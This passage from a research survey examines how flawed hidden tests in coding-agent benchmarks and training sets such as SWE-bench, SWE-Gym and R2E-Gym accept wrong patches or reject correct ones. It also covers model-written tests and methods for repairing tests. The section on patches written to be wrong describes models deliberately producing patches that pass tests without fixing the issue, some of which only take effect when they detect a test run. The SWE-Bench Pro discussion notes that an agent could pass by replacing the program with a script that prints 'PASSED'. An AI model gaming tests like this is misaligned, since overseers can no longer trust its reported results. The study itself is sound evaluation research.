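The 51 patches are undecided mostly because the issues leave out details of the required behavior. In matplotlib-25311, a user could not save a figure to a file with Python's pickle module because the figure contained a canvas object that pickle can't handle. One agent's patch removes the canvas before saving, so the loaded figure has no canvas. Wang, Pradel and Liu call this a common practice for such problems. The developers' fix makes the canvas available again after loading. A test can easily detect this difference, but the issue doesn't say whether a loaded figure needs a canvas.

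The four patches judged correct differ from the gold patch for other reasons. In two cases, the developers had included a change unrelated to the issue, and the agent left it out. In the other two, the generated test used an invalid input, for which the program has no expected behaviour.

The 77 patches differed from the developers' most often because the agent made the same change in a slightly different way (36 cases). In 21 cases the agent changed something that the developers left alone, often to handle an extra situation, and in 4 it left out a change that the developers made. Extra handling can make a patch more robust or introduce a new bug, and the comparison alone doesn't show which.

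The gold patch is one of several acceptable answers. An auditor who treated each of its behaviours as a requirement would reject correct patches, as overly strict hidden tests do. To call a patch wrong, the auditor also needs a reason to prefer the gold patch's result, which can come from the issue or the software's earlier behaviour.

### UTBoost and later searches

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had people review the evidence before calling any task's tests insufficient. They gave GPT-4o the issue, the existing tests and an outline of the repository. The model chose where to add new tests, first by file, then function, then line, and wrote them. The team ran the new tests on the gold patch and on agents' patches that had passed the existing tests. When the results differed, two authors reviewed the tests and patches and agreed on whether the original tests had been inadequate.

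One of their cases is seaborn-3010, from a charting library. The fix was meant to let a curve-fitting function handle missing data. An agent's patch removes missing values from the x and y columns separately, then raises an error if the columns differ in length. The patch passes the original test, which has missing values in both columns, but raises the error when only x has a missing value.

Yu, Zhu and colleagues found weak tests in 26 SWE-bench Verified tasks, all of which OpenAI's annotators had accepted. Agents had passed these tasks with 584 patches, and new tests showed that 92 of these patches (15.7%) were wrong. In SWE-bench Lite, a selection of 300 SWE-bench tasks, they found 23 tasks with weak tests, and 170 of the 599 passing patches for those tasks (28.4%) were wrong. These percentages cover only tasks with weak tests, so the rates for all passing patches must be lower.

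(The paper's headline figure of 345 wrong patches mixes in a second cause. SWE-bench's grading script reads test names from a log, and it sometimes misread them. In one Django task, it took the words "Regression for #9362" for the name of a test. Repairing the script exposed 64 wrong patches in Lite and 79 in Verified, some of which the new tests also caught.)

Yu, Cao and colleagues searched more thoroughly and found far more such patches. They strengthened the tests for half the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and the new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 passing patches from 30 leading agents. However, *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) warns against equating rejected patches with wrong ones. The team had to revise or remove new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks because they required behaviour specific to the gold patch, and the final count still depends on what the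 remaining tests require.

### Wrong passes in SWE-Gym

The figures so far come from evaluation benchmarks, but Zhang and colleagues measured the share of wrong patches among those that earned a reward in a training collection. Their training set contained 512 SWE-Gym tasks that had passed their audit for tests that reject correct patches. Of these, 42 passed only after the team added missing requirements to the issue. Their 9-billion-parameter model attempted each task eight times and produced 1,854 distinct passing patches.

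Claude and GPT models labelled each patch without seeing the gold patch or the tests. When both called a patch incorrect, it counted as a false positive only if a script confirmed the fault. The script had to print the same output on the original code and with the gold patch, but different output with the agent's patch. The auditor then had reason to prefer the gold patch's result, because the agent's patch had changed behaviour that the developers' fix preserved.

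By this rule, 484 of the 1,854 patches (26.1%) are false positives. One of them, a patch for pandas-50796, ignores the `into` argument. Five of the six distinct patches that passed this task's tests are false positives. Both models classified another 36.6% of the 1,854 patches as correct. The remaining 37.3% are undetermined, including 172 patches that both models classified as incorrect but for which no script confirmed a fault.

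The rule probably misses many wrong patches, because it can only detect regressions. Suppose a patch fixes three of the four cases in an issue. Its fault is in the fourth case, where the gold patch and the original code give different results, so no script can meet the rule's condition.

Some of the confirmed false positives may be correct patches, though. The two models often disagreed, with Claude classifying 705 patches as incorrect and GPT 1,088. Two of the paper's authors examined 15 confirmed false positives without knowing the verdicts; one judged only 10 of them incorrect and the other only 12. If those proportions held for all 484, the confirmed share would fall to between 17% and 21%, but 15 patches are too few for a firm correction. The share also counts each distinct patch once, even if the model wrote it eight times.

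Tests that reject correct patches are concentrated in tasks that the model never solves, but false positives are spread more evenly. Of the 432 tasks with at least one passing patch, 224 have a false positive. Between 19% and 36% of passing patches are false positives, whether the model passed a task once or all eight times. The share is similar for patches written during training. Of 300 passing patches sampled at random from runs on these tasks, 87 (29.0%) were false positives.

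Zhang and colleagues' figure of 26.1% for SWE-Gym is more than twice the 11.0% that Wang, Pradel and Liu estimated for SWE-bench Verified. SWE-Gym's tests may be weaker, but this comparison isn't enough to establish that, because Wang, Pradel and Liu searched for differences with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, while Zhang and colleagues used much stronger models from 2026.

### Patches written to be wrong

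All of these patches came from agents that were trying to solve the task. Rajan instead asked models to write patches that pass the tests without solving the issue, and measured how many tasks had tests that accepted such a patch. For each task, the attacking model received the issue, the fail-to-pass tests and up to the first 30 lines of the gold patch, and could propose up to three patches. The 49 tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, all from Django or the astronomy library Astropy.

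Rajan ran the proposed patches through the benchmark's own grading, then compared the passing patches with the gold patch. A program first checked whether the changed lines were the same. When they differed, a model wrote a script that ran the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. The model also labelled each input by whether the issue describes it. A task counted as accepting a wrong patch if any passing patch gave a different result from the gold patch on at least one input.

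Claude Sonnet 4 found passing patches for 14 tasks, but comparing the patches showed that on three of them it had only reproduced the developers' fix. When Rajan withheld that fix from the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, 28 of its 91 passing patches still matched it. A small bug may have only one short fix, and the model may also have remembered some fixes from its training data.

| Attacking model | Tasks accepting a patch that differs from the gold patch on any input | Tasks where it differs on an input from the issue |
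|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the gold patch | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The tests were the same in all three rows, so a rate of this kind depends on the attacker as well as the tests, and it means little unless the attacker is named. It also depends on the number of tries. Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 28 or 29 tasks in each of three runs, but on 35 different tasks across the three runs combined.

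Many of the wrong patches give the right answer only for the values in the test, and some take effect only if they detect that a test is running. Others are close to acceptable, so the right-hand column is the safer measure. Rajan read Sonnet 4's patches and, counting only clear cheats, found a rate of 16.3%. An agent in training normally sees neither the hidden tests nor the gold patch, so it would have more trouble finding such patches than these attackers did.

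Across 134 public submissions to the benchmark, agents passed the 28 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 had cheated on in its first run more often than other tasks of similar difficulty, by 28.6 percentage points. But Sonnet 5.5 had found a passing patch, right or wrong, for only 32 tasks, and those 32 show almost the same gap, so the gap mostly reflects which tasks are easy to pass. Combining the three runs leaves some evidence that weak tests also inflate agents' scores, but it is modest.

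There is less evidence of this kind for training collections. Rajan found that the tests for between 2 and 4 of 16 R2E-Gym tasks accept a wrong patch from Sonnet 4. The count is a range because the run had not stored enough of the patches for two tasks to check them. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) tests a much larger pool of tasks, drawn from R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench V2 and another collection. A model with access to the hidden information writes patches that depart from the issue or the gold patch, and runs them through the scorer used in training. Zhang and colleagues report that the project found tests that were too loose in 4,889 tasks.

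### Wrong patches in released training data

Rajan also examined the 5,016 passing trajectories on which the SWE-smith team had fine-tuned a model. He recovered 3,973 of the patches and set aside the 280 that matched the gold fix. He then ran one remaining patch per task from 12 repositories alongside the gold fix and got a clear result for 873 patches.

Of the 873 patches, 530 (60.7%) gave a different result from the gold fix on at least one input, and 169 (19.4%) did so on a case that the issue describes. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed those 169 against the issue and judged 60 of them, or 6.9% of the 873, to be wrong fixes. It found 18 unclear and called the other 91 harmless because they differed only in details like ordering, formatting or random draws.

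In 15 of the harmless cases, the trained patch follows the issue more closely than the gold fix does. A model wrote these issues, and its descriptions did not always match the code that the gold fix restores. If Rajan had counted every difference from the gold fix as a fault, he would have wrongly rejected those 15 patches.

The figure of 6.9% depends on the reviewer. A second model, which did not see the first one's verdicts, agreed that 56 of the 60 patches were wrong and called another 32 wrong. The rate is 6.4% if both reviewers must agree and 10.5% if one is enough. No person checked any of these verdicts, and the 12 repositories are not a random sample of the collection.

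Some of the wrong patches have serious errors. One restored a list of 589 syntax highlighters but loaded only 400 of them. Another repaired a login service but dropped its security checks. A few give the right answer only for the inputs used in the test.

The rate for SWE-smith is much lower than the 26.1% for SWE-Gym, but the two studies looked for different faults. Zhang and colleagues counted changes to behaviour that the gold patch left unchanged. Rajan counted faults on cases that the issue describes, and did not review the 361 patches that differ from the gold patch only on other cases. Zhang and colleagues would count a patch that solves the issue but breaks an unrelated feature as a false positive, while Rajan probably would not.

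Rajan repeated the check on two more sets of training data. Of 485 R2E-Gym patches, 81 (16.7%) behave differently from the gold patch on a case from the issue, and the model reviewer judged 26 (5.4%) wrong. In Open-SWE-Traces, NVIDIA's set of attempts at SWE-rebench V2 tasks, he found 9 wrong fixes among 384 rewarded patches (2.3%). The 2.3% figure is a lower bound, because he tested each patch with only two short scripts and did not review 164 patches that behave differently only on cases outside the issue.

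Seven of those nine patches are partial fixes or break something else. The other two passed because the developers had put several changes into one pull request, and the tests check only the changes unrelated to the issue. An agent can therefore ignore the issue in these two tasks and still earn the full reward.

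## Tests written by models

Many changes in a project's history have no GitHub issue, and some have no tests. Training a coding agent on a change requires both, but language models can write whichever is missing. Jain and colleagues used models this way to collect over 2.5 times as many tasks for R2E-Gym as human-written issues would have allowed.

Some agents also write tests for their own patches before submitting them, and some training methods reward a program for passing tests that another model wrote. The hardest part of writing these tests is usually stating what a correct program should return.

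### Where the expected result comes from

A model writes a test in roughly the same steps as a developer. It reads the issue and the code, picks a behaviour to check, and sets up whatever the code needs to run, such as a file or a database. It then chooses an input, calls the code, and asserts that the result equals an expected value. A mistake in the setup usually crashes the test, which is easy to notice, but a test with a wrong expected value runs normally and looks like any other test.

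In *RM-RF*, Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026) had a 32-billion-parameter model add tests to existing Java, Python and Go projects. Of the 13,029 generated tests in their main groups, 1,486 (11%) had syntax errors or failed when run. But the model could take the expected values from the existing code's behaviour. In a repair task, the existing code is wrong and a useful test has to fail on it, so the expected values have to come from somewhere else.

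Suppose an issue asks for a function `working_days(start, end)` that counts the weekdays from `start` to `end`, including both dates. For a Monday and the Friday of the same week, it should return 5. A test writer can get this expected value in three ways.

If there is a reference solution, such as the developers' fix, the test writer can run it and record its output as the expected value, which is then as reliable as the fix. But the fix also has behaviour that nobody asked for. If it returns −1 when the dates are in the wrong order, a test that expects −1 will reject a patch that raises an error instead.

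Without a reference solution, a model writing tests can sample many solutions, run them all on the same input and use the most common output as the expected one. This works well when incorrect solutions make different mistakes, because then only the correct ones agree. It fails when incorrect solutions share a mistake. For example, if nine of 16 sampled solutions forget to count the last day, the most common output is 4 instead of 5.

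In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) checked tests in a more trustworthy way, by comparing the outputs of human solutions. They used competitive programming problems, for which many people have submitted solutions. For each problem, a model wrote ten programs that generate inputs, and the team drew 15 candidate tests from each program. They kept a test only if the human solutions agreed on the output. Even then, a failure on a new test could mean that the test was invalid, that the solution had been mislabelled as correct, or that the problem was unsuitable. Filtering out tests, solutions and problems left 2,723 of the original 12,275 problems. A GitHub issue typically has only one accepted fix, so there are no other human solutions to compare it with.

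The model's remaining option is to work out the answer from the task description, which amounts to guessing when the task is hard. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how often such tests are correct in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*. Tests written by Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a 14-billion-parameter model, were correct 73% of the time on a set of basic Python problems but only 21% on problems from the competition site Codeforces. A model can write correct tests more often by choosing inputs with obvious answers, but those inputs also tend to let incomplete programs pass.

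### How R2E-Gym makes and checks its tests

R2E-Gym includes code changes that came without tests. For these, Jain and colleagues gave a model the developers' patch as a reference solution and asked it to write tests that reproduce the bug. The tests had to fail on the old code and pass on the new.

A model then wrote the issue using the commit message, the patch, the tests and the test output from before and after the change. It was told to describe an input that fails and what should happen instead, including any error message, without giving away the solution. In one issue, for the web library aiohttp, the model wrote that the library rejects the route name `test.test:test` but should accept it.

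The model is given the tests, but the issue it writes may not cover all of them. If several tests fail, the model is instructed to focus on the most informative one or on a subset. The reward still depends on all of the tests, so an agent could lose it over behaviour the issue doesn't mention.

The check against the developers' patch removes any test whose expected value contradicts that patch, but it can't remove a test that fits the patch so closely that it rejects other correct patches. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the database Redis, where a number passed from a script could arrive in scientific notation, which one command doesn't accept. One correct patch changes how the scripting code formats the number, and another changes a condition in a separate conversion library. Both pass a test that runs a script and checks the stored value, but only one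 would pass a test that checks for a call to a particular helper function. A model that has just read the developers' patch can easily write the second kind of test.

### Longer suites catch more and reject more

Models write tests easily, so a builder whose tests are too weak can ask for more. The usual reward requires a patch to pass every test, so an added test can reject a wrong patch that the other tests missed, but it can also reject a correct patch if its expected value is wrong.

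Suppose each test independently has a 5% chance of a wrong expected value, and every patch fails such a test. A correct patch then passes a single test 95% of the time, but passes all ten in a set of ten only 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Suppose also that a test with the right expected value catches a given wrong patch 20% of the time. A wrong patch then passes a single test with probability 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. The figures below assume that half of all patches are correct.

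| Tests in the suite | Correct patches that pass | Wrong patches that pass | Passing patches that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| 5 | 77% | 25% | 25% |
| 10 | 60% | 6% | 10% |
| 20 | 36% | 0.4% | 1% |

With 20 tests, a pass is almost always deserved, but nearly two thirds of correct patches fail.

These failures recur on every run, unlike those from flaky tests. For 40% of the tasks with ten tests, no correct patch can pass.

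A builder who has the developers' patch can run tests on it and discard most of those with wrong expected values, which is why R2E-Gym's check is important. Tests that a model writes without a reference patch can't be checked this way. Real errors aren't independent, because a model that has misread an issue will probably get several expected values wrong in the same way. The errors are therefore concentrated in fewer suites, and more suites are free of errors than if errors were independent. But when the model has misread an issue, some wrong patches pass because they match the wrong expected values.

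### When the coder and the tester make the same mistake

In the `working_days` example, a model might overlook the instruction to include both dates and write a patch that returns 4 for Monday to Friday. If the same model then writes a test, the test probably expects 4 as well, so the faulty patch would pass and a correct patch that returns 5 would fail. More tests based on the same misreading would not catch the error, but would make the result look more certain.

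A common safeguard is to run each test with and without the patch and ignore any that pass both times. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) used this check in their search for patches. It removes tests that check nothing, but it can't detect a misreading shared by the test and the patch. The test that expects 4 fails while the function is missing and passes once the wrong patch is in place, as a good test would with a correct patch.

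Mohsin and colleagues also asked an agent built on a 30-billion-parameter model to review its own work on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. After submitting a patch, the agent could make up to three more passes, in which it read the code, ran tests and could revise the patch. Between 78% and 85% of these passes changed nothing, yet the agent solved only 36.8% of the tasks, so it must often have reviewed a wrong patch and left it unchanged.

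Misreadings only partly explain why a model approves its own wrong patches. The team also ran the model's tests on a fixed set of correct and wrong patches from several sources, not necessarily the model itself. Before any further training, the tests accepted 30% of the wrong patches and rejected 32% of the correct ones. The median test contained no assertions, so it could fail only if something crashed. A model can approve its own wrong patch without misreading anything, because its test hardly checks the result.

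Using a different model to write the tests should help to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. But an ambiguous sentence can mislead both, and models trained on much the same public code may share habits.

### Training the coder and the tester together

Wang and colleagues' method, CURE, trains one model to write both programs and tests. For each programming problem, the model writes 16 solutions and 16 tests. CURE runs every solution on all 16 tests and on the tests that came with the problem, which the team calls ground-truth tests. A solution counts as correct if it passes every ground-truth test.

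Each solution's reward is the number of ground-truth tests that it passes. Each generated test *u* gets the reward

$$R(u) = \begin{cases} \text{number of wrong solutions that } u \text{ rejects} & \text{if } u \text{ accepts every correct solution} \\ -\,(\text{number of wrong solutions that } u \text{ accepts}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose six of the 16 solutions are correct and ten are wrong. A test that accepts all six correct solutions and rejects seven of the wrong ones earns a reward of +7. A test that accepts all 16 or rejects all 16 earns 0. The lowest rewards go to tests that reject correct solutions and accept wrong ones. For example, a test whose expected output reproduces a common mistake earns −4 if it rejects all six correct solutions and accepts four wrong ones.

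The rule comes from an analysis of when a count of passed tests can tell correct solutions from wrong ones. Let *p* be the share of generated tests that are correct, *a* the chance that a wrong solution passes a correct test, and *b* the chance that it passes an incorrect one. Wang and colleagues assume that a correct solution passes every correct test and fails every incorrect one. It then passes a share *p* of the tests on average, while a wrong solution passes *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. The difference is

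$$\mu = p(1-a) - (1-p)\,b$$

If μ is positive, a correct solution will almost certainly pass more tests than a wrong one, given enough tests. If μ is negative, adding tests makes the ranking worse.

In one of the team's experiments, *a* was 36.5% and *b* was 9.1% after training with this reward. With those values, μ is positive as long as more than about 12.5% of the tests are correct. The threshold is this low because an incorrect test usually rejects correct and wrong solutions alike, which lowers every solution's count without changing the order. But if a patch must pass every test, a single incorrect test is enough to reject every correct patch.

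The forgiving result depends on *b* being small, and *b* is large when a wrong solution and the tests share a misreading of the problem. If only 20% of the tests for such a problem are correct, and the wrong solution passes 40% of the correct tests and 70% of the incorrect ones, then μ is 0.2 × 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.7 = −0.44, and a longer suite is more likely to rank the wrong solution first. Averages of *a* and *b* over many problems can hide such cases.

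Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler rule that gives a test a reward of 1 if every correct solution passes it and 0 otherwise. This rule rewards tests that almost any solution passes, and *a* and *b* were higher, at 42.2% and 14.7%.

CURE improved the tests far more than the programs. Starting from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, it raised the share of correct tests on Codeforces problems from 20.7% to 82.3%, while the share of problems solved in one attempt rose from 7.3% to 12.1%. That test accuracy is still too low for a reward that requires every test to pass. If the errors were independent, only 14% of ten-test suites would have no incorrect tests.

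In a separate experiment, the team used generated tests as the reward. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with CURE wrote the tests, and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct trained on them for 150 steps. A second copy of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct trained for the same number of steps on the ground-truth tests. The two copies improved by similar amounts in the accuracy of their programs, the accuracy of their tests, and their ability to pick the best of 16 programs using 16 tests.

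The result is encouraging, but ground-truth tests still had an indirect role, because they were the basis of the rewards used to train the model that wrote the new tests. A run of 150 steps may be too short for a model to find and exploit weaknesses in the tests. The problems were also all self-contained. A test for such a problem consists of an input and the expected printed output, and competition organisers try to state every requirement. In a repository, a test may also need to set up a database and call functions by name, and it may have to be based on a vague issue description.

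Mohsin and colleagues trained a model to write both patches and tests in real repositories. They scored each test partly by how many known wrong patches it rejected. These included failed attempts at the same issue and versions of the current patch with deliberately added faults. The model's tests accepted 12.6% of wrong patches, down from 27% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 80% of correct patches, up from 72%.

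The model-written tests rejected 91% of patches with artificial faults of the kinds used in training, but only 74% of wrong patches that independent models had written in real attempts. The benchmark's own tests determined which patches counted as correct in both training and evaluation. Passing them contributed more to the reward than everything else combined, so the model-written tests supplemented human tests rather than replacing them.

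### Judging many patches for the same issue

Lu and colleagues tested model-written suites much more thoroughly than the standard admission check does. They collected 82,579 patches written by coding agents for 619 tasks in ten programming languages, with about 45 correct and 89 wrong per task on average. Twelve agent setups each wrote a test suite for every task, and the team ran each suite on all of that task's patches.

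| Model | Suites that fail on the original code and pass with the developers' patch | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Suites that also judge every patch correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |

The best setup produced a suite that got everything right for only 9.2% of the tasks (95% interval 7.0% to 11.5%). The top three setups scored too closely to rank.

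A suite fails this standard if it misjudges even one of more than a hundred patches. The tasks are also harder than average, because the team removed those on which various test writers consistently reproduced the bug. The averages for individual patches therefore matter more for training. GPT-5.6 Sol's suites rejected most of the wrong patches but also about half of the correct ones, which would have earned no reward in training.

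A builder who has the developers' patch could discard the suites that fail the admission check, which would probably eliminate many of the wrong rejections. But many faulty suites would still pass. GPT-5.6 Sol's suites passed the check on 367 tasks but classified every other patch correctly on only 57 of them (about 16%).

One suite that passed the check was for an issue in the web server Caddy, which wouldn't start when a user listed several network addresses in the `default_bind` setting. The official tests check the order of the addresses but the model's tests don't, so the model's tests accept a patch that the official tests reject. The model's tests also require an error when `default_bind` is empty, which neither the issue nor the official tests require, so they reject a patch that the official tests accept. Across all the task's patches, the model's tests reject 66.2% of the wrong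 ones and accept 49.1% of the correct ones.

The issue doesn't specify the order of the addresses either, so the official tests may be wrong in that disagreement. Lu and colleagues label a patch correct if it passes the official tests. They first removed tasks whose tests looked weak or tied to one implementation, but some labels must still be wrong, and each wrong label counts against any model-written suite that classifies the patch correctly. The official tests would score 100% because they supply the labels. The results show how often models' tests disagree with human tests, but not how much worse the models' tests are.

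### Developers' and models' tests as rewards

Developers' tests usually have the right expected values for the inputs they cover, at least by the project's own standard, because the maintainers accepted the fix and the test together. Their typical faults are that they check requirements the issue leaves out and cover too few inputs. Tests written by models can have both faults, and can also have wrong expected values. When models write extra tests to repair an existing suite, some of the new tests fail even on the gold patch. Models also sometimes add requirements that nobody had in mind, as in the Caddy example.

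A model that sees the developers' patch when writing tests is more likely to get the expected values right, but its tests may copy accidental details of the patch. A model that sees only the issue avoids this problem, but it may misread the issue, possibly in the same way as the agent whose work it judges.

CURE directly compares the two as rewards for self-contained problems and finds little difference. Jain and colleagues made a related comparison for repositories. They fine-tuned one version of a model on 400 successful trajectories from tasks with real GitHub issues and another on 400 from their synthetic tasks. The first solved 28.0% of SWE-bench Verified and the second 27.8%. But both versions were trained only to imitate successful attempts, whereas reinforcement learning could also have pushed the model away from correct patches that faulty tests had rejected.

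Some evidence suggests that improving generated tests improves the trained model. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on examples of test writing as well as ordinary repair tasks. The model solved 70.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks when they chose the test-writing examples by how well the tests judged many patches, compared with 69.5% when they chose them using only the developers' patch. The difference is small, and they did not test whether it could be due to chance.

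Chambon and colleagues found a larger effect when they rewarded programs for speed as well as correctness. With the original tests, which ran in less than a tenth of a second on average, the reward improved their measure of fast, correct solutions by at most 5%. With larger generated tests and more stable timing, a simple speed reward improved it by 15%, although the share of correct solutions fell by 2–4%. Programs took longer to run on the larger tests, which made it easier to tell fast programs from slow ones, but the more stable timing may explain part of the gain.

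None of these studies compares developers' tests with models' tests as rewards for training the same agent by reinforcement learning on the same repository tasks. Such a comparison would need a separate measure of correctness, because scoring both versions of the agent with developers' tests would favour the version trained on them.

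## Finding and repairing faulty tests

A builder who finds a faulty task can discard it, but discarding every faulty task can remove much of a collection. Zhang and colleagues found faults in more than half of the SWE-Gym tasks they judged. Builders can instead repair tasks. If a hidden test rejects correct patches because the issue leaves something out, adding the missing information to the issue can make the test fair. If the tests accept wrong patches, someone has to write another test, which can have the same kinds of faults.

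### Adding the missing requirement to the issue

An overly strict test can be repaired by relaxing it, for example by no longer checking the exact wording of a message, or by editing the text of the task. Zhang and colleagues relaxed the tests for only one task and otherwise edited the text. Dan and colleagues, who repaired the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, edited the text and never relaxed a test, because weakening a test to fit the instructions changes what the benchmark measures.

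Zhang and colleagues used this procedure:

1. Remove the tasks that no new text could repair. There were 471 of these. For 310 of them, both model families judged the task beyond repair. Nearly all the others had a test that needs a private name or an internal module, or that checks how the code calls a mock (a stand-in object for testing).
2. Have Claude Opus 5.5 write a few requirements that cover every suspect assertion, without file paths, private names or the solution, and append them to the issue.
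3. Check the requirements. A script looks for forbidden paths and names, and both model families check that each requirement matches a suspect assertion. Two models look for leaks of the solution, and an objection from either one rejects the repair.
4. Have the 9-billion-parameter model attempt the repaired task. If two or more attempts fail the same assertion in the same way, the two families debate whether the test is still unfair.
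5. Audit the repaired task again from the start.

Only 184 of 588 attempted repairs succeeded. Another 341 failed a check, 32 failed the second audit, and the model could not write a repair for the other 31. Repairs are difficult because the new text has to specify what the test requires without giving away the solution, and stating the requirement can reveal the solution. In iterative/dvc-4005, the issue is about metrics and plots, but the test calls `DvcTree.open` directly. The repair has to name that method, which also reveals where to make the fix.

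On 154 repaired tasks, the model passed an average of 2.1 more of its eight attempts than before, while its average on 92 unchanged tasks stayed the same. However, adding a hint to a task would also raise its pass rate. The DVC task went from zero passes to seven, as moto-4846 did after one added sentence, but it's hard to say how much of the DVC gain came from making the task fairer and how much from making it easier.

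Dan and colleagues had a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch, check each edit by writing a solution from the edited instructions alone. They kept the edit only if this solution passed the hidden tests. This is a stronger check than asking a model whether the instructions are sufficient, although another engineer might still read them differently. In the Vuls task where agents reported `Sample.app` but the test required `Sample`, the new instructions say to remove the extension. No agent setup had solved the original task, and all five that tried the new version solved it.

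Some instructions also revealed too much of the solution, so the engineers removed those details. One set of instructions, for the email program Tutanota, specified which error-handling block to change and in which function. The new version specifies only which errors the application should raise.

Other repairs changed the grading script. The old script for SWE-Bench Pro applied the hidden tests on top of the files the agent had edited. In one task, every correct patch updates a sample configuration file that the hidden tests also change, so the script could not apply the tests and correct patches failed. Such conflicts caused 44 runs across two models to fail. The new script avoids them by first restoring the files that the tests change. It also grades each patch in a fresh copy of the environment. With the old script, an agent could pass without editing any source code by replacing the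 Python program with a script that prints "PASSED".

### Writing tests that wrong patches fail

Dan and colleagues had their engineers discard 33 tasks with weak tests rather than write new tests. In one of these tasks, the tests for a new cache cover only error cases, so a cache that never stores anything passes. Other teams have had models write the missing tests. The difficulty is knowing what to test, since a model can write any number of tests. The usual approach is to find a wrong patch that passes the existing tests, then write a test that the patch fails.

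SWE-ABS, a method by Yu, Cao and colleagues, starts with the issue, the gold patch and the developers' tests. Its first stage looks for code that no test runs. GPT-5 writes additional tests, then rereads them and loosens any checks tied to the gold patch, such as those for an exact error message or an ordering that the issue doesn't require. SWE-ABS then uses program slicing to trace which other lines in the same function or class affect the lines that the gold patch changed, or depend on them. If a fix changes how the code computes a total, for instance, the slice includes the lines that supply the numbers and the lines that use the total. A coverage tool identifies which lines in the slice the tests still miss, and GPT-5 writes tests that run them.

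The second stage looks for faults that coverage can't reveal. The model writes mutants, variations on the gold patch that pass the developers' tests but are meant to contain a subtle mistake. A majority vote of three model judgments determines whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves the same as the gold patch. SWE-ABS then runs the current tests on the relevant mutants. If a mutant that behaves differently passes, the model writes a test to reject it. If an equivalent mutant fails, the tests are too strict, and the model loosens them.

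The first batch of model-written tests rejected at least one previously passing patch on 190 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Slicing and coverage raised the number to 198, and the mutants raised it to 251. Tests aimed at specific mistakes therefore caught much more of what the first batch had missed than tests that ran more of the code.

Yu, Cao and colleagues corrected the new tests for 53 tasks by hand because the tests were too closely tied to the gold patch. The final count of 2,184 rejected patches includes patches for these tasks. Without them, the count is 1,683. The team examined 100 of the rejected patches and classified 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes.

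*Probe to Generate* describes a similar method, PROBE, with stricter rules for keeping a test. A program makes variants of the gold patch through small mechanical changes, such as swapping `==` for `!=` or making a condition always false, and GPT-5 mini writes others that resemble plausible but slightly wrong fixes. PROBE then removes duplicates and variants that don't change behaviour. A variant that still passes all the developers' tests reveals a gap in them. PROBE found such variants for 385 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The model's variants exposed gaps in the tests for 380 tasks, and the mechanical ones for only 50.

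The model then writes tests aimed at each surviving variant. PROBE keeps a test only if it

- passes on the gold patch,
- fails on at least one surviving variant, and
- still passes after PROBE rewrites the gold patch without changing its behaviour, for example by renaming variables or turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop.

A model also screens out tests that look tied to the gold patch. The rewrites and this screening reduced 1,316 candidates to 1,014 tests, covering 211 tasks. For django-11276, a variant that broke `urlize()` passed the developers' tests, so the model wrote a test that sends text through both `escape()` and `urlize()`. That test rejects an agent's patch that changed only `escape()`.

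*Probe to Generate* reports that its new tests reject 329 of roughly 3,850 passing patches from ten leading agents. Two people examined 66 of the rejected patches and found at most one doubtful rejection. The earlier method UTBoost, using the same model, rejected 129 of the agents' patches, only 14 of which the new tests also rejected. Each method misses most of the wrong patches the other finds, so there are probably many that neither finds.

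### Tests from an agent's own mistakes

SWE-ABS and PROBE create wrong patches meant to resemble agents' mistakes. For SWE-Gym, Zhang and colleagues started from 484 wrong patches that their model had written, each of which already had a script confirming the fault. Turning such a script into a test takes little work, because the gold patch's output supplies the expected value.

The team kept a test only if it passed on the original code and the gold patch, and failed on the wrong patch it came from. The task also needed at least one other rewarded patch that wasn't a confirmed false positive, and the test had to pass on all such patches, so the gold patch was never the only evidence that a correct solution could pass. The team then ran the tests on half of the passing patches from later training runs, and deleted any test that failed on a patch unless both model families had labeled that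 patch incorrect.

This left 493 tests on 143 tasks, which reject 264 of the 484 wrong patches. Another 81 tasks with known wrong patches got no new tests, most often because every passing patch other than the gold patch was wrong. For pydantic-8650, the team built five tests and discarded four because those tests rejected patches on which the model families disagreed. The remaining test rejects one of the task's five known wrong patches.

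The new tests did less well on new patches. In a sample of 87 false positives from training, they caught about a quarter, partly because just over half of the 87 came from tasks without new tests. On the tasks that had them, the tests caught about half. They seem to reject few correct patches, since both model families classified 96% of the rejected patches as incorrect.

### Running each new test on two patches

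All three methods run every new test on the gold patch. Rajan measured how many faulty tests this step removes. His repair loop covered 11 SWE-bench Verified tasks, 8 of which had a patch that passed but was confirmed to be wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 111 tests intended to reject wrong patches, and Rajan ran them on the gold patches. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed. The causes included a wrong import path, a repeated argument, and an assertion that contradicted the function's documented behaviour.

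Adding a test that the developers' own fix fails would do more harm than leaving the suite weak. A patch has to pass every test to earn the reward, so even the developers' fix would no longer earn it.

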